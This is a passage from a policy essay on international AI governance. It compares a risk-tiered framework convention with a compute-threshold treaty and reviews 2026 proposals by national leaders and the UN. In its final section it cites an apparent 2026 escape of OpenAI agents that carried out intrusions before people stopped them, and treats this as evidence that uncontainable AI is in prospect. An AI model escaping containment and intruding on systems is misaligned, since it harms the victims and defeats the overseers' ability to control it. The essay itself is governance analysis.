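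They outlined nine possible protocols. Three would share AI's benefits, and two would deal with how humanity makes decisions about future AI. The other four would cover public safety risks, concentrated power, extremely persuasive AI, and military use. They wanted governments to negotiate the public safety protocol early because the harm could be enormous, might come within a few years, and would hurt every country. They said this would not give it precedence over the others, since governments can negotiate on several subjects at once.

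Under the safety protocol, scientists would assess how much global risk an AI system posed, and the rules would depend on the result:

- Negligible risk: no international restrictions. Each country regulates the system or leaves it alone.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which countries issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
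- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist.

If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, nearly every system would fall into the two lighter categories. Many of the best systems would be off limits to companies if AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably. Neither case would require states to negotiate a new treaty.

When scientists disagree about how risky a system is, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators take a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious. They compare this with nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose experts put the yearly chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%. Regulators would act on the 1% estimate, which is a hundred times the nuclear limit, even though the lowest estimate is about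 equal to that limit. The outcome would depend heavily on who decides which estimates are reasonable, because without that screening a single very pessimistic expert could get any system banned.

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed that proposal and others in 2025 and recommended a narrower treaty. Its duties would begin when a developer used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. National AI safety institutes would choose and revise the threshold. They or other public bodies would test the model during development, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes decided the risk was unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development.

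The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model's risk was acceptable. Researchers disagree about who should bear this burden. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, wants tests that would persuade governments of a danger, such as a trial of whether AI lets non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove safety, as other dangerous industries do, although both accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how their models reach conclusions. If neither side can prove much, the side with the burden usually loses. A government that worries about falling behind in AI will therefore care more about the clause that assigns the burden than about the exact threshold.

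| | CIGI's framework convention | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Scientists' assessment of a system's global risk | Training computation above a threshold |
| First duty | Obtain a licence | Submit to audits |
| Strongest measure | A ban until safeguards improve | A pause in development |
| International laboratory | Runs systems too risky for companies | No exemption for one |
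| Present harms | Mostly left to national law; separate protocols possible on persuasion and concentrated power | Mostly outside the treaty |

Neither treaty would have helped Arup much. Its loss posed a negligible risk to global public safety, so CIGI's safety protocol would have left the matter to national law. Scholefield and colleagues include fake content and bias among the risks they want to reduce, though not harms such as job losses. But a criminal's small deepfake program would fall far below any threshold their treaty is likely to set.

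Both could have applied to the OpenAI incident, if the model was large or risky enough. Auditors would mainly have checked whether outsiders could break in and steal the model, but they might also have noticed that people had overlooked basic precautions.

The narrower treaty is easier to verify. Scholefield and colleagues would have cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report how much computation those customers use, while inspectors tracked chips and visited data centres. These checks would answer Guterres's objection, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), that isolated voluntary pauses will not work if nobody can verify them. One weakness is that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so China would have to trust American tests of American models, and vice versa.

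It also offers little to countries that have no frontier developers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. They considered trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. A framework convention could include benefits from the start, but it might never go beyond statements of intent. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years after its framework convention, but the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention and took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas suggest listing the protocols at the outset, with a timetable for each.

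A framework convention suits a broad assessment better, because governments could turn the experts' findings on one subject into duties without waiting for the rest. But governments need not finish the framework first. If the United States and China were willing to sign a short treaty on the largest models, delaying it would make little sense, and other states could later bring it into a framework as one of its protocols.

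### The proposals of September and November 2026

National leaders have so far proposed something less detailed than either treaty. Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission when it appeared on 21 September. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or India.

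The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that included independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, but did not specify who would make the testing mandatory. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. They focused on frontier models and did not mention fraud, bias or jobs, though they wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

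In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Two weeks later, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", allAfrica reported. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

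Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought the calls at the UN lacked practical solutions. He wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. A large market such as the EU could exclude companies without waiting for a treaty. Barbados could too, but this would have little effect on a company unless other small states did the same.

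At the Bridgetown summit hosted by the UN and Barbados on 23 November, Guterres proposed that states "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, allAfrica reported. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that need it. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reported his earlier argument that when countries agree on how to test AI and who is responsible for it, "safety travels with the technology". A country that imports a model could then rely on another country's tests.

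The one-year deadline reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) is ambitious. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will take place about halfway through that period. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to continue pushing for the proposal. The United States has already rejected global governance of AI.

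The scope is also unsettled. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems. He also warned about AI in military targeting and nuclear command, and about falsehoods that prevent parties to a conflict from making peace. He relied on the Scientific Panel to give every country the same evidence, and he wanted a separate binding treaty on autonomous weapons rather than one agreement covering everything. This is close to combining a broad assessment with narrow binding rules, but he proposed no comparable treaty for falsehoods, the harm on his list that people already encounter every day.

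### The advisory body's conditions for an agency

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body considered whether the world needed an AI agency and did not recommend one. It proposed lighter arrangements, which later led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also proposed a small UN AI office to support them.

But in *Governing AI for Humanity*, its members left open the possibility of an agency. They thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested that formal talks might be justified if developers were on the way to building AI that nobody could control or contain, if systems were in use that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. They also warned that AI is so fast and opaque that a response could come too late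 if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

The escape of OpenAI's agents gives states a reasonable case that uncontainable AI is now in prospect. The case is not conclusive, because people did stop the agents and better security might have contained them. But the advisory body asked only whether such systems were in prospect, so governments don't have to wait until one exists.

Evidence of untraceable systems is weaker, since the victims of the 2026 intrusions learned that the agents were OpenAI's. Tracing would be much harder if a criminal altered a model with published weights and ran it on rented computers under a false name. AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some demanding tasks, including parts of advanced mathematics, but the advisory body did not specify which qualities would count as superintelligent.

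So one of the three conditions is arguably met. That is enough to justify formal talks, but it does not show that an agency is the right result. States could start with what the September leaders proposed, an institution that convenes them when AI passes agreed thresholds, and decide in advance which events would trigger a meeting. These could include an escaped agent that its developer has failed to stop within 24 hours, or a serious attack by an AI system whose operator nobody can identify. A government that opposes an agency today might still agree to attend such a meeting.
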